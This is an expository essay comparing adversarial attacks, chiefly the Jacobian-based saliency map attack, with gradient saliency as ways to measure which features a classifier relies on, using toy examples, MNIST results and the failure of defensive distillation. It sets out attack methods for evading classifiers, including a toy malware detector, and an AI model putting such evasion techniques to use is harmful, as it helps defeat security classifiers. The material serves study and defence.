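# Adversarial examples and gradient saliency as measures of which features a classifier relies on

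## What does it mean for a classifier to rely on a feature?

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers describing something and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes. Each number is a feature, such as the brightness of one pixel in a photograph, one entry in a patient's record, or a 1 or 0 for whether a phone app may send text messages. Most image classifiers are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules down. Training adjusts a network's internal weights, often millions of them, until most of its labels are correct, so anyone who wants to know which features the network relies on has to work that out afterwards.

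An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier give it a wrong or chosen label. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) describes an early case in which changes too small for a person to notice made a network label a picture of a vehicle as an ostrich. Several methods for making such inputs use derivatives to measure how fast the classifier's output changes with each feature, then alter the features with the largest derivatives. Other researchers use the same derivatives to explain a classifier, usually as a heat map laid over the picture. Whether the features an attack changes are the ones the classifier relies on depends a good deal on what "relies on" means, even though the attack and the explanation use nearly the same calculation.

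### From scores to saliency maps

A classifier normally computes one raw score for each class, the logit, and picks the class with the highest. A function called softmax turns the logits S into probabilities P:

P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

where the sum runs over all the classes k. Logits of 2 and 0, for instance, become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. The probability of a class can therefore rise in two ways, because its own logit goes up or because a rival's goes down.

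Real networks are too big to follow by hand, so it helps to have a classifier with three features:

f(x1, x2, x3) = x1(x2 + x3 − x2·x3)

Each feature x lies between 0 and 1, and the input belongs to class 1 when f exceeds 0.5. If every feature is 0 or 1, the bracket equals 1 whenever at least one of x2 and x3 does, so f computes x1 AND (x2 OR x3). For example, f could be a crude malware detector in which x1 is an app's permission to read the address book, x2 its permission to send text messages and x3 its permission to use the internet. The detector flags an app that can read the addresses and send them off the phone.

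The derivative of f with respect to a feature is the rate at which f changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay put. The three derivatives are:

- ∂f/∂x1 = x2 + x3 − x2·x3
- ∂f/∂x2 = x1(1 − x3)
- ∂f/∂x3 = x1(1 − x2)

Each derivative depends on the values of the other features, so it has a numerical value only at a particular input. At x1 = 0.8 and x2 = x3 = 0.5, the bracket is 0.75, f is 0.6, and the input is in class 1. The derivatives are 0.75, 0.4 and 0.4, and together they form the input gradient. A classifier with several outputs has one gradient for each output, and the table of these gradients is the Jacobian, which Papernot and colleagues call the forward derivative. A saliency score is a number for one feature computed from the gradient or the Jacobian, and a saliency map is the full set of scores for one input. The simplest map takes the absolute values of the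 derivatives, which are all positive in this example.

An attacker who may lower one feature by 0.2 should choose x1, because that reduces f to 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 and flips the label. The same change to x2 only reduces f to 0.52. (A change of 0.2 is not small, but this example has only three features.) In general, an attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that F(x + δ) equals the label they want, where F is the classifier. Papernot and colleagues search for it with the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes the features with the highest saliency scores step by step.

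### Sensitivity, contribution and reliance

Sensitivity is the easiest of the three to define, because it is just the derivative:

sensitivity of S to feature i at x = ∂S/∂x_i, evaluated at x

Gradient saliency needs only a model and one input. According to *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), it takes one or a few passes through the network to cover all the features together, while methods that change features and watch the output need more runs as the number of features grows. For a photograph with 150,000 numbers, that difference determines which method people use.

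Contribution is about how much of the output is due to a feature having the value it has. "How much" has to mean compared with something, and that something is the baseline x′, a reference input. The plainest version swaps the feature's value for the baseline's and records the difference:

contribution of feature i at x = S(x) − S(x with x_i replaced by x′_i)

Other versions include integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from the baseline to the input. Methods like these, which score each feature for its part in one prediction, are called attribution methods. The user chooses the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common choices: an input of all zeros, the population average, a draw from the training data, and a blurred copy of the image. It also says that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind.

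*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which sensitivity and contribution differ. A model predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments, as 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar adds more to the prediction if it goes into the second investment. But if the person has $100,000 in the first investment and $1,000 in the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the predicted $115,000 and the second for only $10,000. Ranking the investments by derivative therefore shows where to put the next dollar, but gives the wrong order for how much each contributes to the total. Ancona and colleagues call sensitivity scores local attribution and contribution scores global attribution, and they name adversarial perturbations as a practical use of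 the local kind. Terminology is inconsistent across papers. In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a paper about language models, "saliency" means contribution, and the plain gradient counts as sensitivity.

Both quantities concern a single input. Reliance concerns a population: how much worse does the model do when a feature stops carrying information? Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define "model reliance" as a ratio of two average losses, a loss being any measure of how wrong a prediction is:

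model reliance on feature i = (loss with feature i scrambled) / (original loss)

Scrambling a feature means giving each record the value that another record has for that feature, while leaving its other features and its true label unchanged. The feature keeps its usual spread of values but is no longer related to the true label. If we divide the model's loss after scrambling by its loss before, a ratio of 2 means that the loss doubles, and a ratio of 1 means that the model does just as well without the information.

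The ratio is undefined when the original loss is zero, so Fisher and colleagues allow a difference instead in that case. Suppose the malware detector's labels are all correct, which makes its original loss zero, and the eight combinations of 0 and 1 are equally common. Scrambling x1 changes its value half the time, and the change affects the output in the three quarters of cases where x2 or x3 is 1, so the error rate rises from 0 to 3/8. Scrambling x2 also changes its value half the time, but this affects the output only in the quarter of cases where x1 is 1 and x3 is 0, so the error rate rises to 1/8. By symmetry, scrambling x3 also raises it to 1/8.

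This definition applies to one fixed model. Deleting a feature and retraining is a different experiment because it compares two models, and the second may have learned to get the same information from other features. Equally accurate models can also rely on different features, so a finding about one may not hold for another. Scrambling a feature can also produce records that make no sense. Fisher and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts promotions from age and accumulated wealth, which tend to be correlated. To measure what wealth adds beyond age, they scramble wealth only among people who match on the other features. This conditional measure can be much lower than the unconditional one, and it isn't obvious that either should be called the real reliance.

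### A score on which the measures disagree

Consider a model with the score 5a + b. In the data, a is either 1.00 or 1.01, and b is either 0 or 2, each value equally often and independently of the other. The true quantity is 5a + b plus random noise with a variance of 1, so the model is as good as a model can be. With squared error as the loss, the formula that Fisher and colleagues derive for linear models reduces to

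model reliance = 1 + 2 × weight² × (variance of the feature) / (variance of the noise)

The variance of a is 0.000025 and that of b is 1, which gives the last row of this table.

| Measure | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 5 | 1 |
| Change in the score over the feature's range in the data | 0.05 | 2 |
| Contribution at a = 1.01, b = 2, with a baseline of zero | 5.05 | 2 |
| Contribution at the same input, with the average as baseline | 0.025 | 1 |
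| Model reliance | 1.00125 | 3 |

The gradient for a is five times the gradient for b. Over the data, though, a hardly changes the score, and scrambling it barely increases the loss, while scrambling b triples it. The contribution of a depends on the baseline, even though the model stays the same. Measured against a baseline of zero, a accounts for most of the score because it is always about 1 and has a weight of 5. Measured against the average record, it accounts for almost none of the score because every record has nearly the same a.

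The gradient also depends on units. If we record a in thousandths, its values become 1,000 and 1,010, its weight becomes 0.005, and b now has by far the larger derivative. The predictions and the model reliance don't change, and neither do the contributions, as long as the baseline changes units too. Pixels at least share a unit, but the columns of a table, such as age in years and income in dollars, generally don't.

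A better saliency score cannot measure both sensitivity and contribution. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can satisfy both a weak form of local attribution and completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the difference between the output and the output at the baseline. For example, if the output is 5a + b, the local scores are 5 and 1 at every input, but the difference from the baseline varies with the input, so the scores cannot always add up to it.

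### Where gradient explanations came from

In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) used the gradient to explain why a classifier gave a particular input its label. For a classifier with two classes, they defined the explanation as the gradient of the predicted probability at that input. They wrote that this notion of explanation is "not related to the prediction error". They also noted that a feature's importance for one input can differ from its importance across the population. In their toy problem, one class fills a triangle, and both coordinates matter equally for overall accuracy, but along two of the edges the classification depends almost entirely on one of them.

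Their main application was drug discovery, where chemists have to decide how to modify a compound so that it does not cause mutations, which is a question about sensitivity. They trained a classifier on 2,000 compounds, each described by counts of 142 molecular substructures, computed gradients for 4,512 others, and ranked the substructures by average gradient. Nine of ten substructures already known to cause mutations ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. Five known to counteract them had a mean rank of 138. The gradients also matched a known exception. Epoxides, a group of substructures, usually make a compound more mutagenic, but chemists had already found that steroids are immune to this effect, and the epoxide gradients were just below zero in nearly all the steroids that contained them.

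This is good evidence that gradients can recover something true. It probably helped that Baehrens and colleagues had first rescaled the features by their mean and variance, so that one unit of any feature was one standard deviation. The same rescaling applied to 5a + b gives derivatives of 0.025 for a and 1 for b, which ranks b first. Rescaling does not fix a limitation they point out themselves. If three clusters of points lie in a horizontal row and the middle one belongs to a different class from the outer two, the gradient at the centre of the middle cluster is zero. The explanation there gives the horizontal coordinate no weight, even though the class depends entirely on it. Second derivatives can reveal the coordinate's role in this example, but they don't help where the probability is completely flat.

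Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied the method to large image classifiers. They start from a linear model, in which the logit is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and say that the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance. Near any given image, a deep network behaves approximately like a linear model whose weights are the derivatives of the logit with respect to the pixels. So they took the absolute value of each derivative, kept the largest value across the three colour channels at each pixel, and displayed the result as a picture. They also interpreted this map as marking the pixels that need to change least to affect the logit most, which are the pixels an attacker would look for.

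The two readings are not equivalent, and the first starts from models like 5a + b. A weight of 5 does not make feature a important in any sense that involves the data. *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial, also infers importance from weights when it treats the derivatives of a linear model as the contributions of its features. A feature's contribution to a linear score is its weight times its distance from the baseline, which equals the weight only when the distance is 1.

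Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps by using them to find objects in images from the 2013 ImageNet competition. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4% of the test images. The winning entry failed on 29.9%, but it had been trained on images with the objects' positions marked. The result is rather impressive for a network trained only on class labels, and it shows that high derivatives tend to fall on the object. But it is weak evidence about reliance either way, because a network that recognised boats by the water around them would do badly on this test even if its map showed perfectly what it used.

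### From attack to reliance

The inference at issue is that if an attack changes a feature because its saliency score is high, and the label flips, then the model relies on that feature. Papernot and colleagues were more careful and wrote of features "relevant to the adversary's goal". A later survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), makes a much stronger claim, presenting the same saliency map as a way to discover "the importance of each pixel in the decision process". Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, build an explanation method on a related idea. When a classifier mislabels a piece of network traffic, they look for the smallest modification that would correct the label, and use the size of the change in each feature to show which features are most relevant.

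The inference fails for a classifier that answers class 1 when the score 5a + b exceeds 6. In the data, records with b = 0 score 5.00 or 5.05 and records with b = 2 score 7.00 or 7.05, so b determines every label, and shuffling a across records changes none of them. But for the record a = 1, b = 0, raising a by a little over 0.2 flips the label, while b would have to rise by more than 1. An attacker who wants the smallest change, or who follows the gradient, will therefore target a, even though its variation in the data doesn't affect any label.

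A defender of the inference can fairly reply that no real record has an a of 1.2. If the attacker must stay within values that occur in the data, changing a can add at most 0.05 to the score, and only a change to b can flip the label. The inference therefore depends on which changes the attacker may make. It seems most plausible when each feature is 0 or 1, both values are common, and the score is linear, because the weight is then also the amount the score changes when the feature switches. The malware detector meets the first two conditions, but its score is not linear. For an app with all three permissions, the derivatives with respect to x2 and x3 are both zero, even though scrambling either one across the population makes the detector wrong about one app in eight.

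## How does a Jacobian-based attack score features?

To run JSMA, an attacker needs an input, a target class, and the classifier's structure and weights, but not its training data. Papernot and colleagues built the attack as a loop:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current input.
2. Turn the Jacobian into a score for each feature.
3. Change the highest-scoring feature by a fixed amount, θ.
4. Stop if the classifier now gives the target label, or if the number of changed features has reached a preset limit. Otherwise go back to step 1.

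The Jacobian contains the derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to the input features, and is computed by applying the chain rule one layer at a time. Training instead uses derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights.

Papernot and colleagues introduce the idea with a tiny network that has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. They trained it to compute x1 AND x2, with each input rounded to 0 or 1. The network's output is 0.11 at (1, 0.37) and 0.95 at (1, 0.43). Both points round to (1, 0), so the correct answer is 0, but the output at the second point rounds to 1. A change of 0.06 in x2 (the paper prints 0.05) raised the output by 0.84, an average slope of 14. The derivative is small close to (1, 0), so an attacker who started there would have to move x2 much further. Papernot and colleagues conclude that an attacker should focus on features with large derivatives.

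That is useful to an attacker, but it is weak evidence of how much x2 matters to the answer. At both (1, 0) and (1, 0.4), the answer is 0 because x2 rounds to 0. The derivative is larger at (1, 0.4) only because the network's output switches from 0 to 1 nearby.

### The two formulas

With several classes, the derivative of the target's output is not enough, because a change that raises the target may raise a rival faster. The JSMA score therefore combines the target's derivative with the derivatives of all the other classes. Write F_j for the classifier's output for class j and t for the target class. The score for increasing feature i is

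(∂F_t/∂x_i) × |Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i|

unless ∂F_t/∂x_i is negative or the sum over the other classes is positive, in which case the score is 0. The condition on the target rejects features whose increase would lower the target's output. The condition on the sum rejects features whose increase would raise the other outputs taken together.

An attacker can also decrease features, and then every sign flips. The score for decreasing feature i is

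|∂F_t/∂x_i| × Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i

unless ∂F_t/∂x_i is positive or the sum is negative, in which case it is again 0. A negative derivative now helps the attacker, because the target's output rises as the feature falls.

The malware detector f(x1, x2, x3) = x1(x2 + x3 − x2·x3) has only one output, but we can treat f as the probability of class 1 and 1 − f as the probability of class 0. At the earlier input, x1 = 0.8 and x2 = x3 = 0.5, the derivatives of f were 0.75, 0.4 and 0.4, and those of 1 − f are their negatives. If the attacker wants class 0 and may decrease features, the scores are 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 for x1 and 0.16 for each of the others. If the attacker may only increase features, all three scores are 0. The detector is equally sensitive to the features in both cases, so a score of 0 means only that the allowed change doesn't help the attacker, not that the model ignores the feature.

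Multiplying the two factors also favours features that raise the target and lower the other classes by about the same amount. Papernot and colleagues write that a high score marks a feature that will raise the target, lower the other classes, or both. But a feature that greatly raises the target's output and leaves the sum of the others unchanged scores 0. A feature with derivatives of 2 for the target and −2 for the rest scores 4, while one with 5 and −0.5 scores only 2.5, even though it does more to separate the target from the rest.

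### Why the attack changes pixels in pairs

On images, very few single pixels meet both conditions, so Papernot and colleagues score pairs of pixels. They add the two pixels' derivatives before applying the conditions and multiplying. In their example, one pixel has a target derivative of 5, but it scores 0 because its derivatives for the other classes have a positive sum, 0.1. Another pixel has a target derivative of −0.5 and a sum of −6 for the other classes, and it scores 0 because its target derivative is negative. Together they have a target derivative of 4.5 and a sum of −5.9, which meets both conditions and gives a score of about 26.6.

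So a pixel can be in the best pair even if it scores zero on its own. In this example, increasing the second pixel alone would lower the target class's output, but the attack increases it because doing so also lowers the other classes' outputs. Anyone who read the list of changed pixels as evidence for the target class would get the direction of that pixel's effect wrong.

Searching all the pairs of pixels is also slow, because a 28 × 28 image has 306,936 of them. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) estimated that each step on a 299 × 299 colour image would take 2^36 operations, or about 70 billion, and they could not run the attack at that size. When they dropped the pair search, the attack's success rate fell sharply.

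### Logits or probabilities?

The formulas leave open whether F_j is a logit or a probability, and the choice matters more than it seems to. Probabilities add up to 1 at every input, so their derivatives with respect to any feature add up to 0:

Σ_j ∂F_j/∂x_i = 0, and therefore Σ_{j≠t} ∂F_j/∂x_i = −∂F_t/∂x_i

The sum over the other classes is just the target's derivative with the opposite sign. The two conditions become the same condition, and the score reduces to

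(∂F_t/∂x_i)²

This is why the scores for the malware detector were 0.75² and 0.4². Squaring positive numbers doesn't change their order, so with probabilities JSMA ranks features only by the target's derivative. The pair search also becomes unnecessary, because a pair's score is the square of the sum of its two target derivatives, and the best pair is the two features with the largest derivatives.

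The numbers in the pair example, 5 and 0.1, could not have come from probabilities because they do not cancel. Papernot and colleagues write the general formulas with probabilities, but their experiments used the logits, the layer just before softmax. Later papers disagree about which version came first. Carlini and Wagner treat the logit version as the original, and report that the same team switched to probabilities when it attacked networks with a particular defence. Wiyatno and Xu (2018), in *Maximal Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack*, treat the probability version as the original and credit the logit version to Carlini and Wagner. They also say the attack searches for pairs because the sum over the other classes often disqualifies single pixels, though this problem arises only with logits.

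With logits, the factor for the other classes does add information, but it gives every class the same weight. The derivative of a softmax probability does not. *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on interpretable classifiers, derives it for proportional changes in a feature, and the same algebra gives, for ordinary changes,

∂P_t/∂x_i = P_t × (∂S_t/∂x_i − Σ_k P_k · ∂S_k/∂x_i)

where P stands for the probabilities and S for the logits. A feature raises the target's probability only if it raises the target's logit by more than the average over all classes, weighted by their probabilities.

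Suppose the current label has a probability of 0.6, the target 0.3 and a third class 0.1, and that increasing a feature changes their logits at rates of 3, 1 and −5. The target's derivative is positive and the other two add up to −2, so the feature meets both conditions and scores 2. But the average of the three rates, weighted by probability, is 1.6, which is more than the target's 1, so increasing the feature makes the target less probable. Carlini and Wagner describe the opposite mistake. If a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack does not select it, even though the least likely class would still have almost no chance of being predicted. They found it "perhaps surprising" that the logit version works at all.

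Papernot and colleagues chose logits because softmax produces extreme derivatives. The formula above suggests that this need not affect the ranking. When the target's probability is tiny, the factor P_t makes every derivative tiny, but it is the same factor for every feature, so the order doesn't change until the computer rounds the numbers to zero. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to block attacks, causes exactly this by making the logits enormous. Against networks trained this way, Wiyatno and Xu succeeded on 0.1% of handwritten digits with probabilities and on 100% with logits when increasing pixels. (Carlini and Wagner had found that both versions failed.)

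The results on undefended networks conflict. Both teams counted how many changes JSMA needed to reach the easiest wrong class. On handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner reported 20 changes with logits and 17 with probabilities, while Wiyatno and Xu reported 52.0 and 17.9. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, using logits took fewer changes than using probabilities in Carlini and Wagner's tests (20 against 25) but many more in Wiyatno and Xu's (42.2 against 15.5). The networks differed, and perhaps the code did too, but it isn't clear what explains a gap that large.

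The attack can produce two rankings for the same network and input, one from the logits and one from the probabilities, which complicates using either to measure what the network relies on. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the two versions favour slightly different pixel pairs and that both find adversarial examples. Even the logit ranking isn't fixed, since adding the same function of the input to every logit can change the scores without changing any probability.

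### The experiment on handwritten digits

Papernot and colleagues tested the attack on LeNet, an early convolutional network, which they trained on MNIST. MNIST contains 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits, with white strokes (1) on a black background (0). They tried to turn each of 30,000 images into each of the nine other digits, 270,000 attempts in all. They set θ to +1, so each chosen pixel went straight to white, and allowed the attack to change at most 14.5% of the pixels.

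The attack reached the target class in 97.10% of attempts, and the successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Human participants correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of digits with up to about 14% of their pixels changed. Their accuracy fell to 71% when the attack changed more pixels than that. Decreasing pixel values instead of increasing them worked in only 64.7% of 9,000 attempts. The paper's explanation is that removing pixels removes information. Another reason may be that most of an MNIST image is already black, so there is less to decrease.

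The 97% success rate depends on the network. *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks* (Combey, Loison and colleagues, 2020) repeated the attack on two LeNets. It succeeded in 87.3% of attempts on the one that labelled 99.49% of test digits correctly, and in 96.7% on the one that labelled 98.94% correctly.

Fewer than 32 pixels can also be enough. Carlini and Wagner designed an attack that works in the opposite direction to JSMA, first allowing changes to every pixel and then ruling out, step by step, the ones that contribute least. With randomly chosen targets on MNIST, it changed 16 pixels on average, while the two versions of JSMA changed 45 and 56 on the same network. A more recent optimisation method, in *A modified exact penalty approach for general constrained ℓ0-sparse optimization problems* (2025), needed about 11, although on a different network and only 100 images. JSMA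 never undoes a change, so some of the pixels it selects may turn out to be unnecessary.

In another experiment, Papernot and colleagues ran the attack on a completely black image, once for each target digit. For 0, 2, 3 and 5, the result clearly looks like the target, which they took as a sign that the maps find features relevant to a class. This is probably the best evidence in the paper for reading the scores as an explanation. But when Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment on their own network with their stronger attacks, none of the results was recognisable as a digit. An attack can apparently alter a black image so that the network classifies it as a 3 without making it look like a 3, so the recognisable shapes may come partly from how JSMA searches.

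### A score for an input and a target

The formulas contain t, so each input has one saliency map for each possible target. Suppose the input is a handwritten 1 and consider just three classes: 1, 7 and 4. Increasing pixel u, where a 7 has its top bar, changes their logits at rates of −1, 3 and −1. Increasing pixel v, on the left where a 4 has its slanted stroke, changes them at rates of −1, −1 and 3. If the attacker wants a 7, u scores 3 × 2 = 6 and v scores 0. If the attacker wants a 4 instead, the two scores swap, even though the image and the network are the same.

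A JSMA map for turning a 1 into a 7 leaves out every pixel that would only strengthen the 1, whereas the maps of Simonyan and colleagues ignore signs. The JSMA map shows which pixels would help turn this image into a 7 by changing few features, which is what the attack was designed to find. Changing few features is a sensible goal when each change could do damage, as in a malware file that has to keep working.

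The MNIST results also vary with the target. Papernot and colleagues found that 1 and 7 were very hard to produce from other digits, while 0, 8 and 9 were easy. They could predict this fairly well by counting the positive entries in the first saliency map for a given target. Targets with fewer positive entries were harder to reach. The count is useful, but it only measures how many moves are open to the attacker.

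### What later versions changed

Wiyatno and Xu's maximal JSMA removes the need to choose a target. At each step, it scores every pair of pixels for every class, both for increasing and for decreasing their values, and makes the change with the highest score. With ten classes, each pair has up to 20 scores. In their comparison on MNIST, using probabilities, maximal JSMA changed 14.1 pixels on average, against 17.9 for ordinary JSMA with the easiest target. On CIFAR-10 it changed more pixels than ordinary JSMA, 19.1 against 15.5, even though it had more options at every step. Choosing the highest-scoring change at each step evidently does not always minimize the total number of changes. Maximal JSMA also shows anyone reading the original map as an explanation how much of the ranking came from the attacker's choice of target and direction.

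The weighted JSMA of Combey and colleagues fixes the equal treatment of the other classes. They give the example of an input with probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 for three classes and 0 for all the rest, where the attacker wants the second class. The original score gives the classes at 0 as much weight as the one at 0.5, although their probabilities can't fall any further. The weighted score multiplies each rival's derivative by its probability:

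(∂S_t/∂x_i) × |Σ_{k≠t} P_k · ∂S_k/∂x_i|

If the target's derivative is positive and the weighted sum is negative, the target's probability must rise, which the original conditions did not guarantee. In the earlier example with logit rates of 3, 1 and −5, the weighted sum for the two rivals is 0.6 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3, so the feature now scores 0. On the more accurate LeNet, this change raised the success rate on test digits from 87.3% to 97.0%. The original score therefore gave considerable weight to classes that had little or no effect on the decision.

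Their Taylor JSMA also accounts for how far a feature can move. It multiplies each derivative by the distance between the feature's current value and its maximum, which estimates the effect of raising the feature to that maximum. The success rate rose again, to 98.7%, and the number of changed pixels fell from 44.6 with the original score to 35.5.

In the malware detector, when x1 = 0.6 and x2 = x3 = 0.28, f is about 0.29, so the app is in class 0. The derivatives are 0.48 for x1 and 0.43 for each of the others, and x1 gets the highest original score. But x1 can rise by only 0.4, and raising it to 1 brings f to 0.48, which is still class 0. Raising x2 to 1 brings f to 0.6 and flips the label. Multiplying each derivative by the remaining distance gives 0.19 for x1 and 0.31 for x2, which correctly ranks x2 higher. The estimate is exact here because f is linear in each feature when the others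 are fixed. A derivative times a distance is closer to a contribution than to a sensitivity, but the comparison is with the feature's maximum rather than with a baseline chosen for explanation.

*FastJSMA* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) removes both the full Jacobian and the pair search. It computes one gradient for suppressing the current label and another for promoting the other classes, then rescales and adds them. With eight changed pixels on CIFAR-10, this flipped the label of 43.98% of images, compared with 43.79% for an untargeted version of JSMA, and took 2.9% of the time JSMA needed. It also runs on ImageNet-sized photographs, where JSMA ran out of memory.

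Gao and colleagues are wrong to call their formula mathematically equivalent to the original, because a sum, unlike a product, gives credit to a feature that has only one of the two desired effects. The nearly equal success rates also don't show that the rankings are equally good, because FastJSMA gets several tries at each image, each aimed at a different class. With a single try, it succeeded only 35.2% of the time. Still, a quite different scoring rule can reach about the same success rate, so a successful attack is weak evidence that its ranking of features was right.

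All of these versions choose pixels using derivatives, which describe the effect of slight changes, but the attack may then change those pixels all the way to black or white. During a search for adversarial examples, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared the predicted and actual effects of changing one more pixel to an extreme value. It measured these effects on the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models. It was −0.09 on a standard CIFAR-10 model and ranged from −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models.

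The highest-ranked pixels may be the worst ones to change. On two robust ImageNet models, the derivatives predicted that changing a pixel from the top 0.1% would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but it rose by 0.02 to 0.05. These measurements come from late in a different kind of search, so they aren't a direct test of JSMA. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* builds on them with an attack that draws pixels at random with only a mild preference for highly ranked ones, and keeps a change only if the loss improves. On the two models used to tune the attack, following the ranking closely left 13.0% and 11.0% of images correctly classified, while following it loosely left 7.4% and 7.8%.

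## What does the gradient at one input tell us?

Taylor's theorem states what a gradient establishes. For a smooth function S, an input x and a change δ,

S(x + δ) = S(x) + g·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Here g is the input gradient at x, and g·δ is the sum of each feature's derivative times its change. The Hessian H is the table of second derivatives, which measure how fast each first derivative changes as the features change. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6 in size, where ‖δ‖ is the length of δ and L is an upper bound on how fast H varies between x and x + δ. Gradient saliency uses only g and leaves out the Hessian term and the remainder.

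Halving δ halves g·δ, but it cuts the curvature term ½ δᵀHδ to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth. So unless g·δ is zero, a small enough change in that direction has almost exactly the effect the gradient predicts. The theorem guarantees nothing more, and how small the change must be depends on H. Two functions can have the same gradient at x and behave very differently a short distance away.

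In the malware detector f = x1(x2 + x3 − x2·x3), take x1 = 0.8 and x2 = x3 = 0.5 again, where f is 0.6. If x2 and x3 both rise by h, the gradient predicts an increase of 0.8h, but the true increase is 0.8h − 0.8h². For h = 0.1, the prediction of 0.08 is close to the true increase of 0.072, but for h = 0.5, the prediction is 0.4, twice the true increase of 0.2.

The ratio of the curvature term to the gradient's prediction, |δᵀHδ| / (2|g·δ|), equals h in this example. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses the same ratio to score how reliable gradient estimates are inside language models. The gradient usually predicts the effect of a change well when the ratio is well below 1, but near 1, curvature can alter the size or even the sign of the effect. The ratio grows in proportion to the length of the change, so a gradient that works well for a change of 0.01 may be useless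 for a pixel that goes from black to white.

Many image classifiers are not smooth, because they are built from ReLUs. A ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged (ReLU(z) = max(0, z)). If a network has no other nonlinear parts, its logits are exactly linear within small regions of the input space and have kinks at the borders. The gradient's prediction is therefore exact within the region containing x but can be badly wrong beyond its border. The derivatives at x can't be used to detect this error, because H is zero throughout the region.

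### Small gradients on features that matter

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 after that. At x = 2 its derivative is 0, even though x contributes the entire output relative to a baseline of x = 0, where the output is 0. The feature is saturated, meaning it has already had its full effect and small changes to it don't affect the output. The second and third derivatives are also 0, so they don't measure its contribution either.

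Sarpong and Commey list sensitivity as a requirement for attribution methods, which means a feature that changes the prediction must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this requirement at x = 2, but integrated gradients does not.

Softmax saturates in the same way. Carlini and Wagner followed straight lines from images to adversarial examples on undefended networks. The target class's logit changed almost linearly, but its probability followed an S-shaped curve that was nearly flat near the original image. For one attack objective they tried, the average gradient was about one millionth at the original image and 0.5 at the closest adversarial example.

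Redundancy also produces zero derivatives, and it is harder to detect than saturation. For the app with all three permissions, (1,1,1), x2 and x3 both have a derivative of 0. Removing either one leaves f at 1, because the app can still send the addresses out by the other route, but removing both brings f to 0. In the saturated example, a large enough change to the feature reveals its effect, but here no change to x2 alone has any effect, so testing features one at a time gives the same wrong impression as the gradient.

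JSMA would also have trouble here. If the app has to keep its access to the address book, the attacker can't change x1, and the scores of x2 and x3 are both 0. Searching over pairs doesn't help, because JSMA adds the two derivatives, and their sum is also 0. With the curvature term, the formula correctly predicts that removing both permissions lowers f by 1, because the mixed second derivative of f with respect to x2 and x3 is −x1, which is −1 here.

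### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, tried to protect networks by making their gradients small, because they reasoned that large gradients let small changes to the input cause large changes in the output. Their method, defensive distillation, divides the logits by a number T, called the temperature, before applying softmax. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. They trained one network at a high temperature, then used its probabilities as labels to train a second network of the same design at the same temperature. After training, they set T back to 1 to use the second network.

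Distillation seemed to work very well as a defense. With at most 112 features changed, JSMA reached its target in 95.89% of attempts on a standard MNIST network and in 0.45% on a network distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10, its success rate fell from 87.89% to 5.11%. Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed. Distillation had made the gradients extremely small. On CIFAR-10, 7,908 of the 10,000 test images had a mean gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰, compared with 8 for the undistilled network.

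Papernot and colleagues' formula for the Jacobian shows that raising T shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities if the logits stay fixed. But during distillation training, the softmax divides the logits by T, so the network learns to make them about T times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the ten logits summed to 5.8 on average for a standard network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100. When T is set back to 1, logits that large saturate the softmax so much that 32-bit arithmetic usually rounds the gradient to zero.

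The size of the gradient at an input has very little to do with robustness. Suppose we multiply every logit of a classifier by 100. The highest logit is still the highest, so no label changes, and the smallest change to an input that flips its label stays the same. But the gradients of the logits become 100 times larger, while those of the probabilities can almost vanish. If there are two classes and one logit leads the other by 5, the derivative of the leading class's probability is 0.0066 times the derivative of the lead. After the multiplication, the lead is 500 and that factor is about 10⁻²¹⁷.

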